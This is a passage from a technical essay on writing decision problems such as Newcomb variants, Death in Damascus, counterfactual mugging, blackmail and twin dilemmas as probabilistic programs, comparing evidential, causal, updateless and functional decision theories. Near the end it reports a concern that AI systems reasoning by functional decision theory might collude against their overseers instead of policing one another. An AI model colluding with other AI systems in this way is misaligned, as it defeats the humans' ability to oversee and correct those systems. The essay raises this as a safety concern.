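theory ← 1/10 EDT + 1/10 CDT + 8/10 neither
smoke ← case (theory, gene) of
          (EDT, any)         ↦ no
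          (CDT, any)         ↦ yes
          (neither, present) ↦ 4/5 yes + 1/5 no
          (neither, absent)  ↦ 1/5 yes + 4/5 no
cancer ← gene
```

The gene is now present in 74 per cent of smokers and 26 per cent of abstainers. An EDT agent abstains because its expected utility is −739 for smoking and −260 for abstaining. A CDT agent still smokes because its corresponding values are −499 and −500, so the entries `no` for EDT and `yes` for CDT are correct. The programmer can also let `theory` depend on `gene`, which gives Neal's case.

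The entry for EDT has what Sjölander calls a "touch of circularity", because it depends on how smokers and abstainers fare, which depends on what the EDT agents do. Sjölander replies that each agent's model exists before the act and causes it, and the population may then match the model. The programmer therefore has to find entries consistent with their own consequences.

There may be more than one consistent answer. Suppose everyone follows EDT. If they believe that 4/5 of smokers would have the gene, they all abstain, so there are no smokers to provide evidence against the belief. If they believe that smokers and abstainers have the gene equally often, they all smoke, and again no evidence contradicts the belief. In both cases, the outcome depends on a conditional probability for an act that nobody performs, and the programmer has to supply that probability.

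### Death in Damascus

CDT has its own difficulty with the probability of the agent's choice. In Death in Damascus, Death waits for the merchant in the city he predicts the merchant will choose. Suppose Death predicts correctly 4 times in 5, and that surviving has utility 10 and dying has utility 0 in either city. Let r be the probability that the merchant goes to Aleppo.

```
plan ← r Aleppo + (1 − r) Damascus
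death ← case plan of
          Damascus ↦ 4/5 Damascus + 1/5 Aleppo
          Aleppo   ↦ 1/5 Damascus + 4/5 Aleppo
city ← plan
```

EDT values each city at 10 × 1/5 = 2 for every r strictly between 0 and 1, so it is indifferent. CDT replaces the last line, which leaves Death in Aleppo with probability 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r. The merchant survives in whichever city Death is not, so CDT values

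Damascus at 10(0.2 + 0.6r) and Aleppo at 10(0.8 − 0.6r).

| r | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo | CDT goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 7.4 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | either |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 | Damascus |

The advice is always to go to the city the merchant is less likely to choose, so it flips at r = 1/2. Neither city is better in both states, whereas taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is. A programmer who wrote `uniform{Damascus, Aleppo}` as a seemingly harmless placeholder would find a tie and miss the instability.

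If r is only the share of merchants who flee, the merchant can follow the advice and has nothing further to decide. But if r is his credence that he will flee, following the advice changes r. A merchant who is 90 per cent sure that he will flee sees that he should stay, becomes confident that he will stay, and then sees that he should flee.

### Decisions that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed that agents should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives once we suppose the agent has decided on it. To test this, a program must represent the final decision separately from the act, because the test involves working out how the agent would fare if it decided on one act but performed another.

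In the running Newcomb example, suppose the predictor's forecast matches the agent's final decision 4 times in 5. If the agent has decided to take only B2, then B2 is full with probability 4/5. Taking only B2 is worth $8 and taking both boxes is worth $9, so the decision is not ratifiable. If the agent has decided to take both, taking both is worth $3 and taking only B2 is worth $2, so taking both is the only ratifiable act. An evidentialist who accepts Jeffrey's test therefore agrees with CDT. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats adopting this test as a conservative revision of evidential theory, whereas the tickle defence leaves the theory unchanged.

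The test does not select a choice in the Damascus problem. A merchant who has decided on Aleppo values Aleppo at 2 and Damascus at 8, and the numbers reverse if he has decided on Damascus. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who introduced the problem into decision theory, thought CDT was right to leave the merchant undecided, since he has no ratifiable choice.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms proposed that agents reach a decision gradually. The agent calculates the value of each act using its current credence about what it will do, shifts that credence towards the better act, and calculates again. It stops when the credence no longer changes.

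Suppose the merchant follows CDT and repeatedly adds to r 0.05 times the value of Aleppo minus the value of Damascus. Starting from 0.9, r falls to 0.66, then to 0.564 and 0.526, and settles at 1/2. Larger steps could make him overshoot and swing between the cities, so Skyrms let the credence change continuously.

If fleeing costs 1, the values are 2 + 6r for Damascus and 7 − 6r for Aleppo, and the merchant settles at r = 5/12. Under EDT, Damascus is worth 2 and Aleppo 1, so the merchant is no longer indifferent and stays. Khan uses the same payoffs with a Death who is right 99 per cent of the time and gives the resting point as 0.474, but setting the two causal values equal with those figures gives about 0.449.

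Evidential agents can deliberate in this way too, which allows a more careful test of the tickle defence. Let p be the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. EDT prefers one box whenever the probability that B2 is full is more than 1/10 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. This gap starts at 0.6. If deliberation never changes the gap, p falls towards 0 and the agent takes one box.

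Eells and Jeffrey thought that the gap would close as the agent learned its own mind. Skyrms modelled this with a gap that shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the gap is 2.4p(1 − p), which is 0.6 when p = 1/2 and 1/10 when p is about 0.04 or 0.96. An agent that starts above 0.96 becomes certain of taking both boxes. Any other agent ends up at about 0.04, nearly sure of taking one box, so the two theories do not reliably agree.

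Eells replied that agents feel an urgency to act, which pushes them out of indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of an agent's preferences, so appealing to it would amount to a new theory. He instead lets the gap close as deliberation goes on, whatever the value of p. Once the gap falls below 1/10, taking both boxes looks better and p rises to 1. Huttegger concedes that this fails if the agent can't fully uncover what drives its choice, for instance because the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

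Khan applies Huttegger's method to Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10 and fleeing costing 1. EDT is then indifferent when

P(Death in Aleppo | stay) + P(Death in Aleppo | flee) = 0.9.

In Newcomb's problem, the condition concerns the difference between two conditional probabilities. Deliberation shrinks that difference to zero, so the agent always ends up taking both boxes. In Damascus, the condition concerns their sum. If the two probabilities move towards each other at the same rate, which Khan considers plausible, their sum stays constant and their starting values determine the outcome. If Death is equally accurate in both cities, the sum is 1, which is above 0.9, so the evidential merchant becomes certain of staying. The deliberating causalist stops at a probability of 5/12, and Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has not reconciled the two theories.

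This conclusion takes the causalist's resting point as the standard to match, which is open to question. At r = 5/12 both cities look equally good, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer that mixture to staying. James Joyce treats the mixture as an option for a merchant who has a random device to choose for him. A merchant without one is merely undecided, and 4 times in 5 Death will still be waiting in the city he goes to.

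## Choosing acts or policies when the agent sees something first

The merchant in Damascus must choose a city without knowing where Death is waiting. If he could read Death's itinerary first, he would go to the other city, and Death could no longer be right 4 times in 5. Showing an agent a forecast of its own choice can make a story inconsistent, so the programmer has to be careful about what the predictor forecasts.

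The standard problem of this kind is Transparent Newcomb, which MacDermott and colleagues trace to Gibbard and Harper. The agent faces two transparent boxes, B1 and B2, and B1 contains $1. The predictor puts $10 in B2 if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only B2 on seeing it full. Suppose this forecast is right 4 times in 5, whatever the agent would do. The agent sees $10 in B2 and must decide whether to take only B2 or both boxes.

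### The choice as a function of the box

A single act no longer describes the agent, which may do one thing with a full box and another with an empty one. It needs a policy. The small language cannot store a function in a variable, but this policy has only two entries, so two variables can hold it:

```
if_full ← uniform{both, one}
if_empty ← uniform{both, one}
prediction ← case if_full of
               both ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
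               one  ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
box ← case prediction of
        both ↦ empty
        one  ↦ full
choice ← case box of
           full  ↦ if_full
           empty ↦ if_empty
payoff ← case (box, choice) of
           (full, both)  ↦ $11
           (full, one)   ↦ $10
           (empty, both) ↦ $1
           (empty, one)  ↦ $0
return payoff
```

The line for `choice` looks up the entry for whichever box the agent sees. The predictor reads only `if_full`.

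An updateless theory fixes both entries and runs the program without observing the box. Take the policy of taking only B2 if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. B2 is then full with probability 4/5, and the average payoff is

4/5 × $10 + 1/5 × $1 = $8.20.

The other three policies work the same way.

| If B2 is full | If B2 is empty | Chance that B2 is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
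| only B2 | both | 4/5 | $8.20 |
| only B2 | only B2 | 4/5 | $8.00 |
| both | both | 1/5 | $3.00 |
| both | only B2 | 1/5 | $2.20 |

Observing the two entries gives the same result as intervening on them, because nothing earlier in the program influences them. The best policy takes both boxes when B2 is empty, since the predictor ignores that response and the agent would gain nothing by leaving the $1.

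EDT and CDT instead begin with `observe box = full`. Every remaining run has $10 in B2, so taking only B2 pays $10 and taking both boxes pays $11. Both theories therefore recommend taking both. The agent's choice may still be evidence about its policy, and so about what the predictor was likely to do, but the agent can already see what the predictor did.

The accuracy of the predictor matters only to the updateless calculation. With accuracy p, large prize L and small prize s, taking only B2 when it is full, and both boxes otherwise, beats always taking both if

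p > L/(2L − s).

For prizes of $10 and $1, this threshold is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. It is slightly lower than the ordinary problem's 55 per cent because the agent still collects $1 whenever it finds B2 empty. Once the agent has seen that B2 is full, taking both boxes pays $1 more for any predictor that sometimes errs.

The updateless calculation differs from the other by evaluating a policy instead of an act and by leaving out the observation. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary. If the programmer keeps `observe box = full` and then observes `if_full = one` or `if_full = both`, the values are again $10 and $11. If the programmer drops the observation but still conditions on the act, the values are about $6.15 for `choice = one` and $3.86 for `choice = both`. The agent would then take only B2 whether the box is full or empty, which forfeits the extra 20 cents.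 These values also depend on the uniform draws for the entries, because an act alone does not determine which policy produced it.

### Decision rules in a causal graph

MacDermott and colleagues generalise this device with the mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has one variable for each event. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each event, its mechanism, whose value sets the probabilities of the event given its causes. In a program, the mechanism corresponds to whatever is to the right of the arrow, once the programmer has made it a variable that other lines can read. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule. With only one decision, the decision rule is the policy, so `if_full` and `if_empty` together are the decision rule for `choice`.

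In the graph for the ordinary Newcomb problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the predictor's mechanism. This arrow plays the same role as the disposition in the common-cause program. The transparent version adds an arrow from the prediction to the decision, since the agent sees the prediction's result. Unlike the similar arrow in the prediction-first program, this one is causal, because changing the prediction would change what the agent sees and could change what it does.

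The graphs let MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories along two axes. The first is how a theory computes expected utility. An evidential theory conditions. A causal theory intervenes in an ordinary causal model. A functional theory intervenes in a model where changing the agent's decision procedure also changes the output of every other copy of it. The second axis is whether the theory is updateful, meaning that it evaluates acts given the agent's observations, or updateless. For the evidential theories, the two formulas are

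E[U | act, observations] and E[U | decision rule].

The causal and functional theories put do( ) around the act or the decision rule. This gives six theories, which MacDermott and colleagues compare on three problems. In the third, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent faces an opponent with the same source code.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
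| EDT | only B2 | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | only B2 | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | only B2 | only B2 | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | only B2 | only B2 | defect |
| FDT | only B2 | only B2 | cooperate |

One sentence in the paper has CDT taking one box in the transparent version, but this must be a slip, since CDT takes both boxes in the surrounding argument and in the table.

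In Transparent Newcomb, the answers depend only on whether the agent chooses an act or a policy. Updateless CDT takes only B2 in both versions of Newcomb's problem. It needs no unusual notion of causation to do this, because the predictor reads the decision rule, so intervening on the rule changes the forecast. In the common-cause program, do(disposition = one) had the same effect.

Applying the six theories also requires different information. An updateless evidentialist can use a record of which rules past agents followed and how they fared. For updateless CDT, an experimenter would have to randomly assign rules, rather than acts, to agents. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover the effects of the interventions that functional theories require. They suggest substituting updateless EDT, since it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems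 that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Their FDT also simplifies Yudkowsky and Soares's version by selecting a whole decision rule instead of only the rule's output for the current observation.

### Predicting the act instead of the policy

In some versions of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor simply forecasts what the agent will do. A program for these versions has no workable order of lines, because the forecast depends on the choice, the choice depends on the contents of the box, and the contents depend on the forecast. In a causal graph, these dependencies form a cycle.

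Besides the trouble with notation, a policy can contradict the predictor's stated accuracy. If an agent takes both boxes when B2 is full and only B2 when it is empty, any forecast the predictor makes about its act will be wrong, so the predictor can't be right 4 times in 5. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this conflict doesn't depend on causation. Even the purely statistical claim that most agents who take only B2 find it full, and most who take both find it empty, is false of a population of such agents.

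A post-selection program can hide the contradiction. It draws the forecast first, lets the agent respond to the box, and keeps only the runs in which the forecast matches the act. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give the following results.

| If B2 is full | If B2 is empty | Forecasts that survive | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| only B2 | both | either | $5.50 |
| only B2 | only B2 | only B2 | $10 |
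| both | both | both | $1 |
| both | only B2 | none | undefined |

Under the policy in the top row, either forecast would come true, so the story doesn't determine whether the box is full. The $5.50 is an artefact of drawing the forecast with a fair coin. The contrary agent in the bottom row makes either forecast false, so every run is rejected.

An imperfect predictor makes things worse, because the program no longer fails visibly. If the program keeps matching runs with probability 4/5 and mismatched runs with probability 1/5, a fifth of the contrary agent's runs survive, since all of them are mismatched. Normalisation then gives an average payoff of $5.50, even though the predictor is wrong in every run.

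The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with this by forbidding agents to follow such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to have the predictor forecast the agent's response to one particular observation, a solution that Gary Drescher also uses, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. This is a special case of MacDermott and colleagues' general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the decision rule and not on the decision. The programmer can then choose any probabilities for the forecast given the rule, and any for the act given the forecast, without creating a cycle. The contrary agent no longer creates a paradox and earns $2.20, the worst result of the four.

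### Why two papers disagree about EDT

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* reports that EDT, "perhaps surprisingly", takes only one box in Transparent Newcomb, but MacDermott and colleagues report that it takes both. Both papers use the name EDT and describe nearly the same scenario.

The first paper models this problem with a diagram and prints no code for it. But it does give a general scheme for evidential decisions and a program for the ordinary problem. Following those, and using the running sums, a plausible reconstruction is:

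```
prediction ← uniform{both, one}
choice ← case prediction of
           both ↦ uniform{both, one}
           one  ↦ uniform{both, one}
observe prediction = choice
observe choice = one
```

The payoff is $10 if the agent takes only B2 and $1 with `observe choice = both` as the last line, so EDT takes only B2. The line for the choice lets the agent respond to what it sees, but the query has no line specifying what it saw. The calculation is therefore the same as for opaque boxes, which fits the paper's remark that the result follows "with the same reasoning".

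MacDermott and colleagues condition on the agent's observations as well as on its act. In the reconstruction, this means adding `observe prediction = one`, so the agent knows that B2 is full.

That line alone does not produce their answer, however. If the predictor is perfect and the forecast was `one`, no run remains in which the agent takes both boxes, so EDT cannot compare the two acts. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this because their predictor errs once in a hundred cases. Both the observation and the error rate matter:

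| Predictor | Is there a line observing the full box? | Value of only B2 | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | no | $10 | $1 |
| perfect | yes | $10 | undefined |
| right 4 times in 5 | no | $8 | $3 |
| right 4 times in 5 | yes | $10 | $11 |

If the reconstruction is right, the first paper reports the top row and MacDermott and colleagues the bottom one, with different sums.

The third row also suggests that the query without the observation compares the two policies that ignore the box, since its values, $8 and $3, are those of always taking only B2 and always taking both. The first paper's result is thus closer to an updateless choice between two constant policies than to EDT as most people define it, which conditions on everything the agent knows. Di Lavore and colleagues omit the section on evidential decision theory from the extended version of 2025.

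### Choosing whether to look

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* agrees with MacDermott and colleagues. It describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent prefers not to look because it can foresee that it would take both boxes if it did. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes either way.

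To put a value on looking, an evidential agent has to decide how much of its own future behaviour to count as evidence. Here the paper finds two natural extensions of EDT to sequences of acts:

- Action-evidential theory conditions on the history so far and the next act.
- Policy-evidential theory conditions on the history so far and on everything the agent would do from now on, including its responses to things it may never see.

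Both require time consistency, meaning the agent must not plan an act it would reject when the time came to act. They achieve this by working backwards from the last decision.

The difference shows up if we apply them to the running sums, using the prediction-first program and assuming that looking is no evidence about the forecast. An action-evidential agent gives the box an even chance of being full. It will take both boxes afterwards, so looking is worth the average of $11 and $1, or $6. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on the fact that it would take both boxes whatever it saw. This is evidence that B2 is empty, and looking is worth only

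1/5 × $11 + 4/5 × $1 = $3.

Taking B2 without looking is worth $8 to either agent, so one would pay up to $2, and the other up to $5, to avoid a free look inside the box.

CDT has only one extension. The paper proves that intervening on the next act and intervening on the whole future policy always give the same result. Intervening on the whole policy does not change the probability of what the agent observes next, because future interventions affect only later events and intervening on an act gives no evidence about the act's causes.

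The paper also gives a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which a parasite causes uncomfortable symptoms and makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet the kitten, takes this as a sign that it does not have the parasite, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no conclusion until a kitten appears, so it sees the doctor, and then refuses to pet the kitten. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten. The policy-evidential reasoning seems the strangest of the three, since the agent forgoes treatment because of how it would act toward a kitten it may never meet.

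Despite its name, policy-evidential theory is not updateless. Its agent conditions on the history so far, which is why it takes both boxes after looking. The agent's plans must also be time consistent, which rules out the plans that make updateless agents distinctive. For example, the paper explains that a policy-evidential agent could not make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rained. The plan would not be time consistent, because once the rain came the agent would usually have something better to do.

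### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that would leave the $1 behind in Transparent Newcomb usually sees $10. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays gets nothing in return. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $1. On heads, it gives the agent $10, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows the rules and must decide whether to pay after the coin has landed tails.

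With a perfect predictor, the program can use the policy in place of the forecast:

```
policy ← uniform{pay, refuse}
coin ← uniform{heads, tails}
payoff ← case (coin, policy) of
           (heads, pay)    ↦ $10
           (heads, refuse) ↦ $0
           (tails, pay)    ↦ −$1
           (tails, refuse) ↦ $0
return payoff
```

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $1 = $4.50, and refusing is worth $0. After `observe coin = tails`, paying is worth −$1 and refusing is still worth $0. Under MacDermott and colleagues' formulas, all three updateful theories recommend refusing and all three updateless theories recommend paying.

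A less accurate predictor doesn't change this division. If the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, paying is worth $3.50 beforehand and refusing is worth $1. The policy of paying is better whenever the accuracy exceeds 55 per cent, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the agent again gives up $1 for a better chance of $10. Here, though, an agent who pays on tails knows that it won't get the $10, because the observe statement removes all the runs in which the policy of paying brings a benefit.

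### Two kinds of blackmail

Updateless choice can also mean refusing to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called Evidential Blackmail, which later papers call XOR blackmail. An AI agent that trades on the stock market has invested in a company with a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent would pay on receiving the message. The researcher explains all of this in the message.

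```
policy ← uniform{pay, refuse}
scandal ← 0.004 yes + 0.996 no
message ← case (scandal, policy) of
            (no, pay)     ↦ sent
            (yes, refuse) ↦ sent
            (no, refuse)  ↦ none
            (yes, pay)    ↦ none
choice ← case message of
           sent ↦ policy
           none ↦ refuse
```

The agent loses $150 million if there is a scandal and $100 million if it pays.

If the message arrives, EDT conditions on `message = sent` and then on each act in turn. Paying leaves only the runs without a scandal, for a loss of $100 million, while refusing leaves only the runs with one, for a loss of $150 million, so EDT recommends paying.

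A CDT agent also learns from the message, but then sets its choice without changing the probability of a scandal. Paying costs an extra $100 million whatever that probability is, so the agent refuses.

An updateless theory compares the policies before any message. An agent that would pay loses

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

on average, against $0.6 million for an agent that would refuse. The payer gets the message 996 times in 1,000 and the refuser only 4 times. Neither policy affects the chance of a scandal.

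Updateless EDT therefore refuses, although it conditions just as EDT does. Either intervening on the act or evaluating the policy before the message arrives is enough to protect the agent. MacDermott and colleagues also expect updateful FDT to differ from EDT here.

Soares and Fallenstein present this case as one that Eells's tickle defence cannot handle. The case is difficult because the defence requires runs of the program in which the agent acts against its known inclination, and there are no such runs when the predictor predicts the act perfectly.

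CDT does badly in their companion case, Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million can stop it. The researcher will deploy it only if the agent is nearly certain to pay. After deployment, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so CDT pays. EDT also pays, provided the program leaves some chance of a refusal at that point. An agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never deploys the virus against it.

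| Problem and what the agent has seen | EDT | CDT | Updateless EDT and CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | both | both | only B2 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | refuse | refuse | pay |
| XOR blackmail, message | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual Blackmail, virus deployed | pay | pay | refuse |

### The objection that updateless agents ignore what they know

MacDermott and colleagues take the term "updatelessness" from Wei Dai's 2009 proposal. David Gauthier in 1994 and Meacham in 2010 presented almost the same idea, framing it as choosing the best policy instead of the best act. Dai intended his theory to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues group it with FDT because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion.

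The obvious objection is that such an agent disregards facts it knows. Even when it sees $10 in B2, it includes runs in which B2 is empty in the average it uses to choose. Similarly, after seeing the coin land tails, it pays because of what happens in runs where the coin lands heads. We would ordinarily call someone unreasonable for acting on probabilities that ignore what they have seen.

Defenders reply by appealing to precommitment. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in Transparent Newcomb, with the traditional prizes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent following EDT or CDT wins $11,000 on average. If it could bind itself beforehand to take only the second box on seeing it full, it would average $990,010, so either kind of agent would accept the chance to do so. With the sums from the running example, it would pay up to $5.20 for that chance. *Sequential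 Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes a similar case with opaque boxes, in which a causal agent pays $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both. The contract is worth buying if the agent signs before the prediction, because the fine exceeds the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, so the predictor will expect it to take one.

An updateless agent works out what it would have committed itself to doing, and does it. The predictor bases its prediction on how the agent decides, not on whether it has signed a contract, so the agent gets the same results without one.

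This reply shows that an agent benefits from being updateless before the predictor looks. A critic can accept that and still deny that leaving the $1 behind is rational for an agent already facing a full box. Signing a contract beforehand changes the payoffs of the later choice, but wishing one had signed it does not. The defender will answer that agents who reason like the critic seldom see a full box. But that is again a point about policies, and the two sides disagree about whether to judge the agent by its policy or its act.

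The objection also shows that the programmer has to choose the prior probabilities for an agent that doesn't update. In a program, these are the distributions in the sampling statements. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is better only if the prior probability of heads exceeds 1/11. If the program starts after the toss, with `coin ← tails` as its first line, paying yields −$1 and refusing yields $0, so even an updateless theory recommends refusing. To recommend paying, the theory needs a reason to start with the fair coin even though the agent already knows it landed tails.

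## Encoding copies and simulations of the agent

An exact copy of an agent and a perfect predictor of it both produce the same answer as the agent, so a programmer can represent either one by calling the agent's decision function a second time.

The standard decision problem involving a copy is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent and its twin run the same source code in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the twin's are the same with the roles swapped.

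| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent gets more by defecting. But the two run identical code on identical input, so they will make the same choice. The agent will therefore get 3 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect, and can't get the 5 or 0 that would require them to choose differently.

### One call or two

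Let `decide` be a deterministic function that takes source code and returns the act the code produces. The agent can find out what its own code does only by deciding. To represent the agent's uncertainty before it decides, the program draws the code from two candidates: `c`, which produces cooperation, and `d`, which produces defection.

```
code ← uniform{c, d}
me ← decide(code)
twin ← decide(code)
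return (me, twin)
```

A second program calls the function once and copies the result:

```
code ← uniform{c, d}
output ← decide(code)
me ← output
twin ← output
return (me, twin)
```

In both programs, the players both cooperate half the time and both defect half the time, so the programs have the same denotation. The denotations would match for any deterministic `decide`, because two calls on the same input always agree. If `decide` returned the result of a coin toss, calling it twice would give different actions half the time, while copying one result would always give the same action.

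EDT uses only the joint distribution. Observing `me = cooperate` gives a payoff of 3 and observing `me = defect` gives 1, so EDT cooperates in both programs.

The two programs give different results when we intervene on the agent's choice. In the first program, replacing the agent's call with `me ← defect` leaves the twin's call unchanged. The twin still cooperates half the time, so the expected payoff is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 1 = 3 for defecting and 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5 for cooperating. CDT calculates payoffs this way, so it defects. In the second program, replacing the call with `output ← defect` makes both players defect, for a payoff of 1. Replacing it with `output ← cooperate` gives a payoff of 3, so FDT, which uses this calculation, cooperates.

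Either program can yield either answer, depending on where the programmer intervenes. In the second program, setting `me` after the copying changes only the agent. In the first, editing the definition of `decide` changes both players. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the choice of where to intervene using the philosophers' distinction between a type, such as a word, and a token, such as one printed occurrence of that word. CDT intervenes on the token "my action", and FDT intervenes on the type.

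The hardware matters to CDT as well. If one computer runs the code once and sends the result to both rooms, that result is a physical event that causes both acts, and a causal decision theorist who identifies the decision with that event should cooperate. If two computers each run the code, the same theorist defects. Compilers routinely merge identical calculations to save time, and a defender of FDT will find it odd that merging them should change what is rational. The causal theorist can answer that the merger changes what the decision causes.

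EDT and FDT can recommend cooperating even if the twin is an imperfect copy. If the twin matches the agent's act with probability p and does the opposite otherwise, both theories assign cooperating an expected payoff of 3p and defecting p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. They therefore recommend cooperating when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At p = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

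### Physical and logical causation

MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity about interventions. A causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. An informal description usually makes both obvious, but here it allows two ways to intervene on the agent's policy. One changes the physical result of compiling the agent's own copy of the code, which leaves the twin's policy unchanged. The other changes how that source code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin's policy too. The first uses the ordinary, physical notion of causation, and they call a model built on the second "logical-causal".

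This explains why updateless CDT, which takes only B2 in Newcomb's problem, still defects against a twin. Unlike the predictor, the twin does not read the agent's policy. The twin's policy comes from the same source code as the agent's, and changing the agent's compiled policy does not alter that code. Ignoring observations does not help either, because the agent has none.

MacDermott and colleagues see a practical risk in this kind of cooperation. Some AI safety proposals have AI systems police one another, in the hope that none will find it worthwhile to protect the others. Systems that reason according to FDT might instead collude against their overseers.

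The main objection to logical causation is that nobody has explained how to find out what logically causes what. An experimenter can test the physical claim by altering one computer at random and checking whether the other changes. No such test exists for the claim that the twin would have defected if `decide(code)` had equalled `defect`. Installing different code on both computers shows what the new code does, and tampering with one computer's output doesn't change the function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

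Writing a program avoids the difficulty only because the programmer supplies the answer by deciding which lines use `output`. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes this decision explicit by including in the decision problem a "dependence function", which specifies how the agent's policy affects the action taken at each state. For identical twins, the function would apply the same policy in both rooms.

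Sjölander's complaint about mixing subjective and objective probabilities applies to these encodings too. The uniform draw of `code` represents the agent's uncertainty, but in the world both computers already contain one particular piece of code.

### Functional decision theory

An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a fixed mathematical function. In their terms, two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. If both are also pink, their colors are merely correlated, because painting one green would not change the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written a different number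 if the calculator had shown one.

By this test, the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision function, because the predictor's model of the agent computes roughly the same thing, but the lesion in the smoking problem does not, because it computes nothing. To justify treating the cases differently, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two contracts, one to take a single box, binding before the forecast, and one not to smoke, binding before the cancer spreads. The agent would gladly sign the first and reject the second.

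In their notation, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. FDT picks the act a with the highest

E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

FDT differs from CDT in how it handles observations, as well as in which variable it intervenes on. A CDT agent that sees y instead of x conditions on y, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on a different variable, the function's output for the input y. In the Transparent Newcomb program, an FDT agent facing a full box sets `if_full` and keeps the runs in which the box is empty. The variable's name refers to the model that contains it. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a variable for the function's output without knowing that output, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

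Yudkowsky and Soares use Parfit's hitchhiker as one of their arguments for FDT. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent would see nothing to gain by paying once in the city, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind. An FDT agent would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb, with the rescue in place of the full box, and they wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes.

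The theory's formula requires the agent to suppose that `decide` returns an output it doesn't return. This is logically impossible. If `decide` returns `cooperate` for a given input, it must do so, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this by asking what would happen if the agent used some other function. But the predictor models the agent's actual function, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor modelling the other one instead, which raises the same problem.

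### Choosing a program for the environment to run

A programmer can give FDT a simpler form by writing the environment as a function that takes a policy and returns a payoff:

```
environment(policy):
  me ← policy()
  twin ← policy()
  return payoff(me, twin)
```

The agent tries each policy and keeps the best. Cooperating returns 3 and defecting returns 1. No extra operator is needed, because every line that calls the policy uses the new one. In Newcomb's problem, the line for the forecast also calls the policy, so the best policy is to take only B2. In the smoking lesion problem, the line for the gene does not call the policy, so the best policy is to smoke. CDT corresponds to adding a line that overwrites `me` after the policy has run, as a cosmic ray might overwrite a computer's memory.

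The search can include random policies. If the policy cooperates with probability r and each call draws independently, the average payoff is 1 + 3r − r². This rises until r = 1, so randomising does not help with these payoffs.

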